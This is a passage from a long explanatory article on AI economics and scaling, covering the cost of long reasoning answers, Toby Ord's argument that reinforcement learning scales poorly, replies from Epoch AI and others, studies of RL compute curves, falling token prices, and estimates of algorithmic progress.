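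Holding cost constant reduced the rate of improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by only about 15% on the mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark. The SWE-bench Verified estimate is based on just 13 data points. This order is nearly the reverse of Ord's ranking, in which the mock AIME depended most on longer answers and GPQA Diamond least.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL improved maths and coding in ways that did not directly make answers more expensive. The time span also matters, because Ord compared two models released a few months apart, while theirs followed models for about a year and a half. That was enough time for skills that first required long, expensive answers to appear in cheaper models. The GPQA Diamond result is less certain than it looks, because controlling for cost made no difference among the seven models that had set records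 on it.

### Why longer answers change the economics

A developer pays for a training run once but pays for longer answers every time the model responds, so, as Ord put it, companies can't make up the costs of longer answers in volume. If a developer spends an extra $10 million on training, that adds one cent per answer over a billion answers, or a tenth of a cent over ten billion. If longer reasoning instead raises the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 30 cents, a billion answers cost an extra $290 million and ten billion cost an extra $2.9 billion.

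An AI agent's bill can also grow because the agent repeatedly rereads its earlier work during a long task. Providers charge a reduced price for this cached text. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, at low thinking effort, newly written tokens made up 3.6% of all tokens but 54% of the cost. At maximum effort, they made up half the cost, while rereading's share of the cost rose from 27% to 38%.

A more expensive answer can be good value if it is more likely to be right. *Cost-of-Pass* proposes measuring the expected cost of a correct solution, which is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. A 10-cent attempt that works 20% of the time costs 50 cents per correct solution, while a 30-cent attempt that works 90% of the time costs about 33 cents. By this measure, reasoning models were cheapest for complex quantitative problems, and small models were cheapest for basic ones.

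An answer thirty times as long must succeed more than thirty times as often to lower the cost per correct solution. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so this is possible only on problems that the short answer solves less than about 3% of the time. Long reasoning therefore makes the most economic sense on problems that short answers almost never solve, or where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

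### Epoch AI's reply

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI agreed with Ord that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, and that hard tasks often need many steps. But it doubted that the high costs would last, because the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

Part of the fall comes from cheaper tokens, because developers get the same ability from smaller models, run them with more efficient software and buy better chips. Models can also learn to reason in fewer tokens. For example, Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning substantially less wordy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

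On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, such costs fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would then cost $500 two years later at the faster rate, or $2,000 at the slower one.

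Epoch AI warned that this might slow down. Models below some size may not make good general agents, however well they are trained. Small models that learned by imitating larger ones also seem more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

This reply works well for a user who will wait a year to get today's abilities more cheaply, but less well for one who always wants the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, while the cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many of them, the best result becomes ten times as expensive.

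Rising costs may be acceptable if the tasks are also becoming more valuable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, to compare the cost of successful AI attempts with the cost of human work on the same tasks. At the task length each frontier model completed half the time, AI's cost as a share of the human cost had not risen from one model to the next. Even when spending was limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every three months.

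Both findings can be correct. Benchmark questions stay the same while the cost of running models on them rises, whereas METR's measure moves on to longer tasks, for which people also charge more. However, Redwood Research included only successful attempts in its cost ratio. If failures cost about as much as successes, a model that succeeds half the time costs about twice as much per completed task as the ratio implies.

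### Turning long reasoning into training data

Developers can also use expensive reasoning to improve the next model. They have a strong model reason at length about many problems, then train another model on the correct solutions. At 30 cents per answer, as in the earlier example, generating 10 million solutions would have a one-time cost of $3 million. If the new model could then solve similar problems with short answers, its users would save up to 29 cents per answer.

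DeepSeek did something close to this when it copied a reasoning model's skills into V3. According to Epoch AI, that model was an early version of R1 built on an older base, V2.5. The compute used to generate the reasoning model's long answers therefore helped improve V3's answers, including those without a long chain of reasoning.

This weakens the case for treating Ord's split as permanent. An improvement that requires long answers in one generation of models may be possible without the extra length in the next, and comparing one model with its predecessor would miss this.

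The method has limits, though. A small model that learns by copying long chains of reasoning will usually write long chains itself, so at first most of the saving comes from cheaper tokens. To shorten the answers, developers have to select or reward concise reasoning. Like RL, the method works best where a program can check the solutions. Tasks that require many searches or repeated tests of a program can't always be done in a short answer.

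### How fast prices have fallen

Most studies of AI prices pick a level of performance and follow the cheapest model that reaches it. According to a Stanford report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 about two years later. Epoch AI found that the speed of decline varied enormously with the level chosen. The price per token of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions, for instance, fell fortyfold a year.

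Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks and then calculated how the price of a given capability changed across all the models on sale. The rate of price change differs widely between the studies.

| Study | What it tracks | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, cited by PYMNTS | Price per token at GPT-3.5's level | November 2022 to October 2024 | About 19 |
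| Epoch AI, price trends | Price per token at a fixed score | Three years to 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5 to 12 |
| Epoch AI (2026), task costs | Cost of completing a task | Since 2023 | About 13 |
| Zhu | Price per token at a given capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7 |

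The per-token studies are the least useful for judging Ord's argument because they leave out how many tokens an answer takes. Epoch AI later said its study of token prices was not ideal evidence for this reason. Measuring the cost of whole benchmark runs avoids the problem, though the estimates are still imprecise. For SWE-bench Verified, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but they had so few models that the data are also compatible with no decline.

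Zhu's rate is much slower partly because it tracks the average model rather than the cheapest. But even the cheapest models above Zhu's two capability thresholds fell in price per token by only 37% and 57% a year. Zhu's rate also covers only January 2025 to July 2026, so it leaves out the earlier price cuts that the Stanford and Epoch AI figures include. Zhu's index did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

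Leaked test questions could make the price of a given level of ability appear to fall faster than it did, because models that have already seen a benchmark seem more capable than they are. Six of the ten main benchmarks in Zhu's capability scale showed a pattern consistent with such leaks. Without those six, the estimated price fell by about 29% to 32% a year, compared with 40% to 59% with all ten.

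The sharpest disagreement is over the price of a completed task. *The Price of Intelligence* claimed in an August 2026 abstract that this price had "stopped falling" because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. A later version claims only that the data do not establish a decline. Zhu had token counts from just one point in mid-2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate of a thirteenfold annual fall, so they can't refute it.

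By autumn 2026, the cost of a task depended heavily on the choice of model. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks and calculated their costs from prices on 6 October. A basic agent cost about $0.055 per task with a GLM model and $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, roughly 150 times as much. These costs are not adjusted for the quality of the work. Models with similar scores can also differ in cost. Tunguz, an investor, cites mid-2026 figures from Artificial Analysis showing that one run of its Intelligence Index cost $3,357 with GPT-5.5 and $4,685 with Claude Opus 4.8, although the two models scored within a point of each other.

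Token prices sometimes rise as well. Willison notes that Google plans to double the price of two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, on 1 December 2026, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Google says Argon uses fewer tokens per turn, so it can still cost less to use at the same token prices.

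## How far can reinforcement learning be scaled?

If more reinforcement learning (RL) kept improving models without making their answers longer, companies could avoid much of the recurring cost of longer answers. In 2025 the leading laboratories were confident that RL would keep scaling, but Toby Ord, working partly from OpenAI's charts, argued that the period when RL was cheap to scale was nearly over.

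### What the laboratories claimed

In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that RL for reasoning was "very early on the scaling curve" because every company was still spending little on it. He said that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could make good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He expected this period to end quickly as everyone scaled up RL.

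Researchers outside DeepSeek drew similar conclusions from its work. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that the RL behind R1 cost about $1 million, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions pretraining a single model. More RL had clearly helped R1, so Epoch AI expected much better results soon.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that large-scale RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that OpenAI had increased training compute another tenfold for o3. McAleese of OpenAI attributed o3's large improvement over o1 to the larger scale of RL, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. At the launch, the researcher Ananya Kumar said that o3 simplified its own clumsy code and double-checked its results without being programmed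 to, and that it "just organically learns to do these things," as quoted by R&D World.

Amodei went further in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. When Patel pointed out that RL, unlike pretraining, had no publicly known scaling law, Amodei replied, "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." He said scores rose log-linearly with training time, and that Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks, not just maths contests.

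Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Ord agrees that the curves have this shape but objects that RL's line is not steep enough. Amodei's answer included no numbers showing its slope.

### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

Ord began his paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, revised in November 2025, with two charts from the launch of o1. One plots the model's score on AIME, a maths competition, against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer. Both show a hundredfold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale. Over that range, the score rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL, and from about 20% to 80% with more compute per answer.

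The RL line is about half as steep, so a given gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concluded that raising the score from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. He checked this against a chart from the o3 launch, which shows three tenfold increases in training compute for o1 and a fourth for o3. Across all four, the score rose from about 26% to 88%.

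Anyone can repeat the calculation from the scores he read off the charts. The result depends on whether the points lie on a straight line or on an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0% and 100%.

| Chart | RL needed for 20% to 80%, straight line | RL needed for 20% to 80%, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (33% to 66% with 100 times the RL) | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o1 and o3 (26% to 88% with 10,000 times the RL) | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

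The figure of 10,000 is at the high end, but it is the right order of magnitude for these charts.

The charts are weaker evidence. OpenAI first published the two o1 charts without numbers on the compute axes. A later version added relative numbers, which confirmed the hundredfold range but didn't show how much compute OpenAI had used. The presenters of the o3 chart didn't explain its compute axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* infers that it shows RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model trained with so little compute in total, including pretraining, would hardly have solved any of the problems.

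Both charts also use AIME, a small test that suits RL unusually well because a program can check every answer. o3 may have differed from o1 in ways other than the amount of RL. If better methods or a better base model produced part of o3's gain, RL alone scales even worse than Ord estimated.

Broader evidence supports the other half of the comparison, that 100 times more inference compute takes a model from 20% to 80%. Ord found about the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a practice version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He acknowledged that some models level off before 80% or improve more slowly.

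Ord said that ten times more RL improves performance about as much as three times more inference. OpenAI's other charts seem consistent with this. To reach the same score, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3, which had ten times as much RL. On software repair and difficult science questions, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5.

The GPT-5 comparison adds little, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL went into that model. Ord said the results would fit a further tenfold increase in RL, but they would fit a threefold or hundredfold increase equally well, with a different exchange rate in each case.

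An exchange rate also works only where both curves are still rising. A model with very little RL may level off well below o3's score however long it thinks, and no amount of inference would then make up for the missing training. This is consistent with Ord's own account of reasoning models, which credits RL with teaching them to use long answers. His exchange rate compares two ways to improve a model that already reasons well, so it is less useful for judging what RL adds to a model that doesn't.

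### The estimate of a millionfold increase

Ord then asked how much more RL it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which by his estimate took 100 times more pretraining compute. He used estimates from Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that a model needs roughly 1,000 times more inference to match the effect of 100 times more training. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching a generation's improvement would take 1,000,000 times more RL.

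Both studies predate o1 and other models trained with RL to reason at length, and Jones studied programs that play board games. RL changed how well models use extra inference compute, so a trade-off between training and inference compute estimated before 2024 may not hold for reasoning models.

Small errors also change Ord's estimate a lot, because he multiplies numbers of tenfold increases in compute. A GPT generation takes two such increases in pretraining. Inference takes 1.5 times as many as pretraining, and RL takes twice as many as inference, so the total for RL is 2 × 1.5 × 2, or six, which means a million times more compute. Lowering the last two factors by a fifth each would reduce the total to 3.84 and the estimate to about 7,000 times, while raising them by a fifth each would increase the estimate to more than 400 million times. Ord called his figure an educated guess, and it supports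 little more than the claim that RL scales less well than pretraining.

Even that claim depends on what the model is meant to do. On AIME, the test he took his slopes from, the small reasoning model o3-mini easily beat GPT-4.5, the product of OpenAI's largest pretraining run up to then. But a new GPT generation improved factual knowledge, writing and many other abilities at once, and no amount of training on competition maths is likely to reproduce all of those gains. The figure of a million is therefore an attempt to convert between different kinds of improvement.

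### When more RL stops being cheap

Ord's cost argument doesn't depend on the figure of a million. Scaling RL looked cheap in 2024 and 2025 because RL initially used so little compute that even a large increase barely changed the total cost of training. In the table below, pretraining compute is set at 1 and RL compute increases tenfold at each step.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
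|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

If RL scales log-linearly, each of these steps brings the same improvement, but the first adds 9% to the cost of training and the last multiplies it by nine.

At least one company may have finished the second step by July 2025. When xAI launched Grok 4, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. Ord took this as a sign that the cheap phase of RL scaling was ending. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that companies were already using more compute for RL than for pretraining, though he was going by "what people say on Twitter", according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

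The Grok 4 chart came from a product launch, and a company that wants to seem ahead in RL has an incentive to overstate how much compute it used for RL. It is also unclear whether xAI counted GPU hours or FLOP. Chips generally do fewer calculations per hour when they generate attempts than when they pretrain a model, so if the bars show equal GPU hours, RL probably used fewer FLOP than pretraining.

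Epoch AI had foreseen the change in May 2025. o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and came out only four months later. Epoch AI calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the compute used in the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

The forecast rested on a rough estimate of how much RL compute companies were already using. Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL training used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of what DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3. The largest training runs used more than 10^26 FLOP, at least 170 times as much. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in seven to eleven months.

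DeepSeek's published GPU hours suggest that the true share for R1 was nearer 5%. Because growth is so fast, a fourfold error moves the date by only two or three months. A more serious problem is that R1 may be a poor guide to o1 or o3. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning performed impressively after RL that used less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute, mainly because it had first learned from o3-mini's written reasoning. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL a model has had.

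On OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about 16 points on AIME. At that rate, a tenfold increase every four months would add nearly 50 points in a year, while the slower fourfold annual growth would add fewer than 10. But better data and methods could have produced much of the improvement so far, so Epoch AI said only that progress might slow.

It also named two obstacles that more chips would not remove. Developers may struggle to find or write enough suitable and varied problems for RL. They may also have to run many experiments to learn which problems and scoring methods work. If the cost of those experiments rises with the cost of the main run, RL spending will reach the limit of a company's budget sooner than the table suggests.

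Ord's own exchange rate shows why a company might keep scaling RL anyway. Suppose it has spent $100 million on pretraining and the same on RL. Another tenfold increase in RL would cost an extra $900 million. Getting the same improvement from longer answers would require tripling the tokens in every answer. If serving the model would otherwise cost $1 billion over its lifetime, that would add $2 billion, so RL would be cheaper. The two options cost the same when lifetime serving costs are $450 million. For the next tenfold increase in RL, the break-even point would be $4.5 billion.

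A company with enough users could therefore justify one or two very expensive increases, which is close to Ord's own forecast. In the first version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published on 20 October 2025, Ord expected one more jump beyond GPT-5 from ten times as much RL. In the November revision, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. He also softened his conclusion that the field may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence effectively, writing instead that it may be losing that ability.

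A millionfold increase is out of reach in any case. xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. According to Ord, a run a million times larger would require replacing each of those GPUs with five new data centres of the same size and would use as much electricity as the world produces in five years.

### How much a model learns from a score

Ord linked RL's poor scaling to how little information each attempt provides, the weakness Karpathy compared to sucking through a straw. If a model succeeds with probability p, learning whether an attempt was right gives it on average this many bits of information:

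H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When half the attempts succeed, each pass-or-fail score provides 1 bit of information, the maximum. When one in 100 succeeds, each score provides only about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was already likely. A score provides no more information about an attempt of 100,000 tokens than about one of 100.

Pretraining gives feedback on every token. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 equals about 2.8 bits per token, or 28,000 bits over 10,000 tokens. An RL attempt of that length provides at most 1 bit. Ord estimates that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

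This somewhat overstates RL's disadvantage. Most of the 28,000 bits come from word choices that nobody could predict exactly. By the original scaling law, only about 3,600 of them come from things a better model could have predicted. And one bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than hundreds about its phrasing.

The argument also doesn't explain the flatter slope in OpenAI's charts. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its line on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep. The line would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as compute increased.

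Answers that get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, could have that effect. If the length of each answer grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times as many attempts, and the line is half as steep. This is only one possible cause, but developers could address it by limiting the length of answers.

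The formula also implies that a problem the model solves 99% of the time provides as little information as one it solves 1% of the time. As the model improves, its old problems become too easy, so developers have to keep finding harder ones that it can sometimes solve.

### A controlled study of RL compute

Ord had to rely on charts that a company chose to publish, but Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran their own experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The team, from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU hours, including 100,000 on a single run. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems. The team kept 1,000 problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each.

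They found that the average success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Improvement is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the model nears the ceiling.

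For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours and predicted the rest. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5% for the success rate, and the model leveled off near 65%. When fitted to the same data, a power law, the kind of formula that describes pretraining, predicted that the success rate would eventually reach 100%.

The team's best combination of methods, called ScaleRL, gave these results in four different settings.

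| Model and setting | C_mid, in GPU hours | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard setting | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Same model, answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Same model, 2,048 attempts per training step instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling, so the differences from the standard setting are probably real.

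Longer answers and larger batches slowed the model's learning at first but raised its final performance, so a developer who stopped after 3,000 GPU hours would have picked the wrong setting. Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, which supports OpenAI's view that a better pretrained model is a better foundation for reasoning.

Some technical changes also raised the ceiling. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that train the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which disrupts training. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns scores into adjustments of the parameters, also raised it. Other choices mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. For example, sending updated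 parameters to the generating chips while they were still generating attempts reduced idle time.

The line between the two kinds of choice is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. When Khatri and colleagues started from ScaleRL and undid one improvement at a time, only the speed changed noticeably. The ceiling stayed within the margin of error, even without the more precise numbers. Several improvements seem to fix overlapping problems, so a detail may matter far less in a good recipe than in a poor one.

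A poor training recipe can also make RL look as if it has stopped scaling. The team's starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU hours, and their version of DeepSeek's method did so after 6,000. Training typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers exceeded the length limit.

With the standard setting, the study's model needed about four times the compute to go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain, whereas Ord's figure for raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% was 10,000 times. These are different quantities, since the model's entire possible gain was smaller than 60 points, but RL was still far more productive in the middle of the curve than Ord's slope would suggest.

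Beyond that stretch, the study's fitted curve implies smaller gains than Ord's line does. By that curve, the longest run had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU hours and 98% after 100,000, so another tenfold increase in compute could add only the last 2%. On Ord's line, a tenfold increase would still add about 16 points.

The formula and OpenAI's nearly straight line are compatible if companies do more than extend the same run. The formula describes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and the longest run went through its problems the equivalent of about 18 times. A company can start a new curve with a higher ceiling by using a larger model, allowing longer answers or adding harder problems. OpenAI's line may join several such curves, although the company has not published enough detail for anyone to check. If so, what RL can achieve depends on how long companies can keep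 raising the ceiling, which takes more than compute.

The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curves mainly predict how well the model does on similar problems. Scores on AIME also rose with compute, but Khatri and colleagues did not fully study how the gains carry over to other tasks. They left agents that work through many steps with tools to future research.

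### What 2026 has added

Later work confirms the S-shaped curve but shows that it is less useful for forecasting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study from October, fitted both the curve used by Khatri's team and a log-linear formula to its own training runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. The two formulas look much the same until the ceiling appears, which usually happens only late in training, after most researchers have run out of compute.

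A laboratory could therefore report log-linear gains, as Amodei did, whether or not it was approaching a ceiling. The study's predictions were highly reliable for maths up to twice the compute used for the fit, and less reliable for coding and planning. Ord's millionfold extension of his trend goes well beyond what these experiments can support, and so does the expectation that the line will stay straight through another three tenfold increases.

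Amodei is optimistic because companies are also broadening what they train on. He compared RL in 2026 to the early GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, he told Patel, and models began to generalise only when GPT-2 trained on a wide sample of the internet. He expects RL to generalise in the same way as it moves from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. Broader training would avoid the kind of ceiling Khatri's team measured, because the set of problems would no longer be fixed. But someone has to build each new RL task and a way to score it.

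Industry analysts thought the strategy was working. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a January article in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote that more RL compute was producing major gains in capability and that laboratories were "laser focused" on increasing that compute. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster.) They had made the same argument the previous June, but it is hard for outsiders to separate the effect of RL compute from that of better tasks and methods.

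The same difficulty has prevented a proper test of Ord's forecast. Models clearly improved after GPT-5, but he had expected another jump or two, so the improvement alone doesn't show he was wrong. He would be wrong if companies got several more such jumps from RL without a steep rise in the total cost of training. To find out, outsiders would need to know how much compute went into RL for each new model and compare models built on the same base at the same answer length. OpenAI changed the base model with GPT-5.5 and has not published how much compute went into it.

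## How much past progress came from new ideas rather than more compute?

Companies usually improve their methods at the same time as they add compute, so a better model is weak evidence for either cause. To separate the two, researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance with better methods. For language models, estimates of this reduction range from a factor of about 1.6 to about 60 per year, partly because they measure different things. The lower estimates imply that past progress came mostly from more compute, and the higher ones that it came mostly from better methods.

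### Measuring better methods in units of compute

Suppose a model took 10^24 FLOP to train last year, and a new model gets the same test results with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training methods have become four times as efficient in a year. A developer who uses 10^24 FLOP now gets a result that would have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods. Researchers call the 4 × 10^24 figure effective compute.

Such clean comparisons are rare. Newer models have mostly used more compute than older ones, and nobody in 2012 trained a language model at 2023 scale to see what the methods of the time could do. Researchers therefore have to estimate statistically how much of the progress came from new ideas.

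Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which each parameter and each training token counts for more as the years pass:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and tokens, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates a and b describe how quickly better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

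The compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), so efficiency improved nearly threefold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3 times). Over the whole period, methods became roughly 22,000 times more efficient, while the compute in use grew about ten-million-fold. Measured in powers of ten, methods contributed 4.3 and compute 7, so methods account for about 38% of the combined growth.

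Anson Ho, the lead author, has since criticised this estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he explains that the formula assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other when fitting the formula. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Updated data also widened the confidence interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

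### From loss to capability

A model's loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to what it can do, so a second team used benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The team then assumed a simple relationship:

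capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods. To estimate k, the team needed models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They found enough data for only three such families, each with four models and all from Meta. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

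The estimate depends on k, because b is whatever progress compute leaves unexplained. The first two Llama families gave estimates of 5× and 4× a year. Llama 3.1 had a lower k, so compute seemed to explain less of the progress and methods more, which raised the estimate to 20× a year. Ho's team distrusted that result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the uncertainty ranged from 1× to 50× a year.

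The remainder also includes gains from longer reasoning, which does not count as training compute. GPT-5 is 0.56 points above GPT-4.5. By this formula, that gain would take about 28 times the training compute, but GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Some of the gain came from letting GPT-5 reason for longer.

### Catching up with an existing model

Aaron Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability falls once a model has reached it. Scher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he tracked the least training compute used to reach it between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell by a median factor of 16 per year, and by a weighted average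 factor of 57.

The results for individual score levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach the level with the highest figure, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. Methods had not improved that much in a week, so Grok 3 had evidently used more compute than it needed, though Scher found that the trend at that level was still very steep without it. After considering other evidence, he estimated catch-up progress at 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

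A developer that comes second knows the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the first developer got there, and can train on the stronger model's answers. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. These advantages help explain how DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, but catching up quickly is weak evidence of how fast methods improve at the frontier.

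Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2025 benchmark study, thought Scher's method overstated even catch-up progress. He pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, may have seen the questions in training, and often use more compute per answer. Yet Shah agreed that three times a year was too low, and their predictions were closer than their argument suggested. Scher predicted that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release would take a twentieth of the compute, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth.

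Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three figures of 3 to 4 times a year. One is the 8-month halving time, which concerns loss after pretraining. Another comes from the falling price of running models, after allowing for cheaper chips. The third is Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 times a year.

### Dividing the credit

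Gains from compute and methods multiply, so researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows fivefold in a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. The share due to methods is ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%. The table shows this share for other estimates, including Ho's more recent best guess of tenfold a year (80% range: 2 to 50), which also covers post-training.

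| Estimate | Improvement in methods per year | Growth in effective compute | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, low end | 1 | 5 times | 0% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 15 times | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, central | 6 | 30 times | 53% |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10 | 50 times | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, high end | 50 | 250 times | 71% |

The central estimates attribute about half of past progress to new ideas, but the range within a single study runs from none to nearly three quarters. Scher's catch-up rates don't belong in the table, because a developer who copies a stronger model doesn't add to what the best models can do.

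The share of progress that comes from new ideas also depends on how fast compute grows. If Ord is right that growth in frontier training compute slowed to less than threefold a year after GPT-4, methods improving threefold a year would account for more than half of the progress since then. Their share would have risen even if methods were improving no faster than before.

### Better text

Ho found his own figure of 10 times a year hard to believe when he compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3. They were released almost six years apart, so at that rate V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. The two models differ in many details, but their basic design is similar. He suggested that much of the improvement came from better data, and another large part from a few inventions that become more valuable as compute grows.

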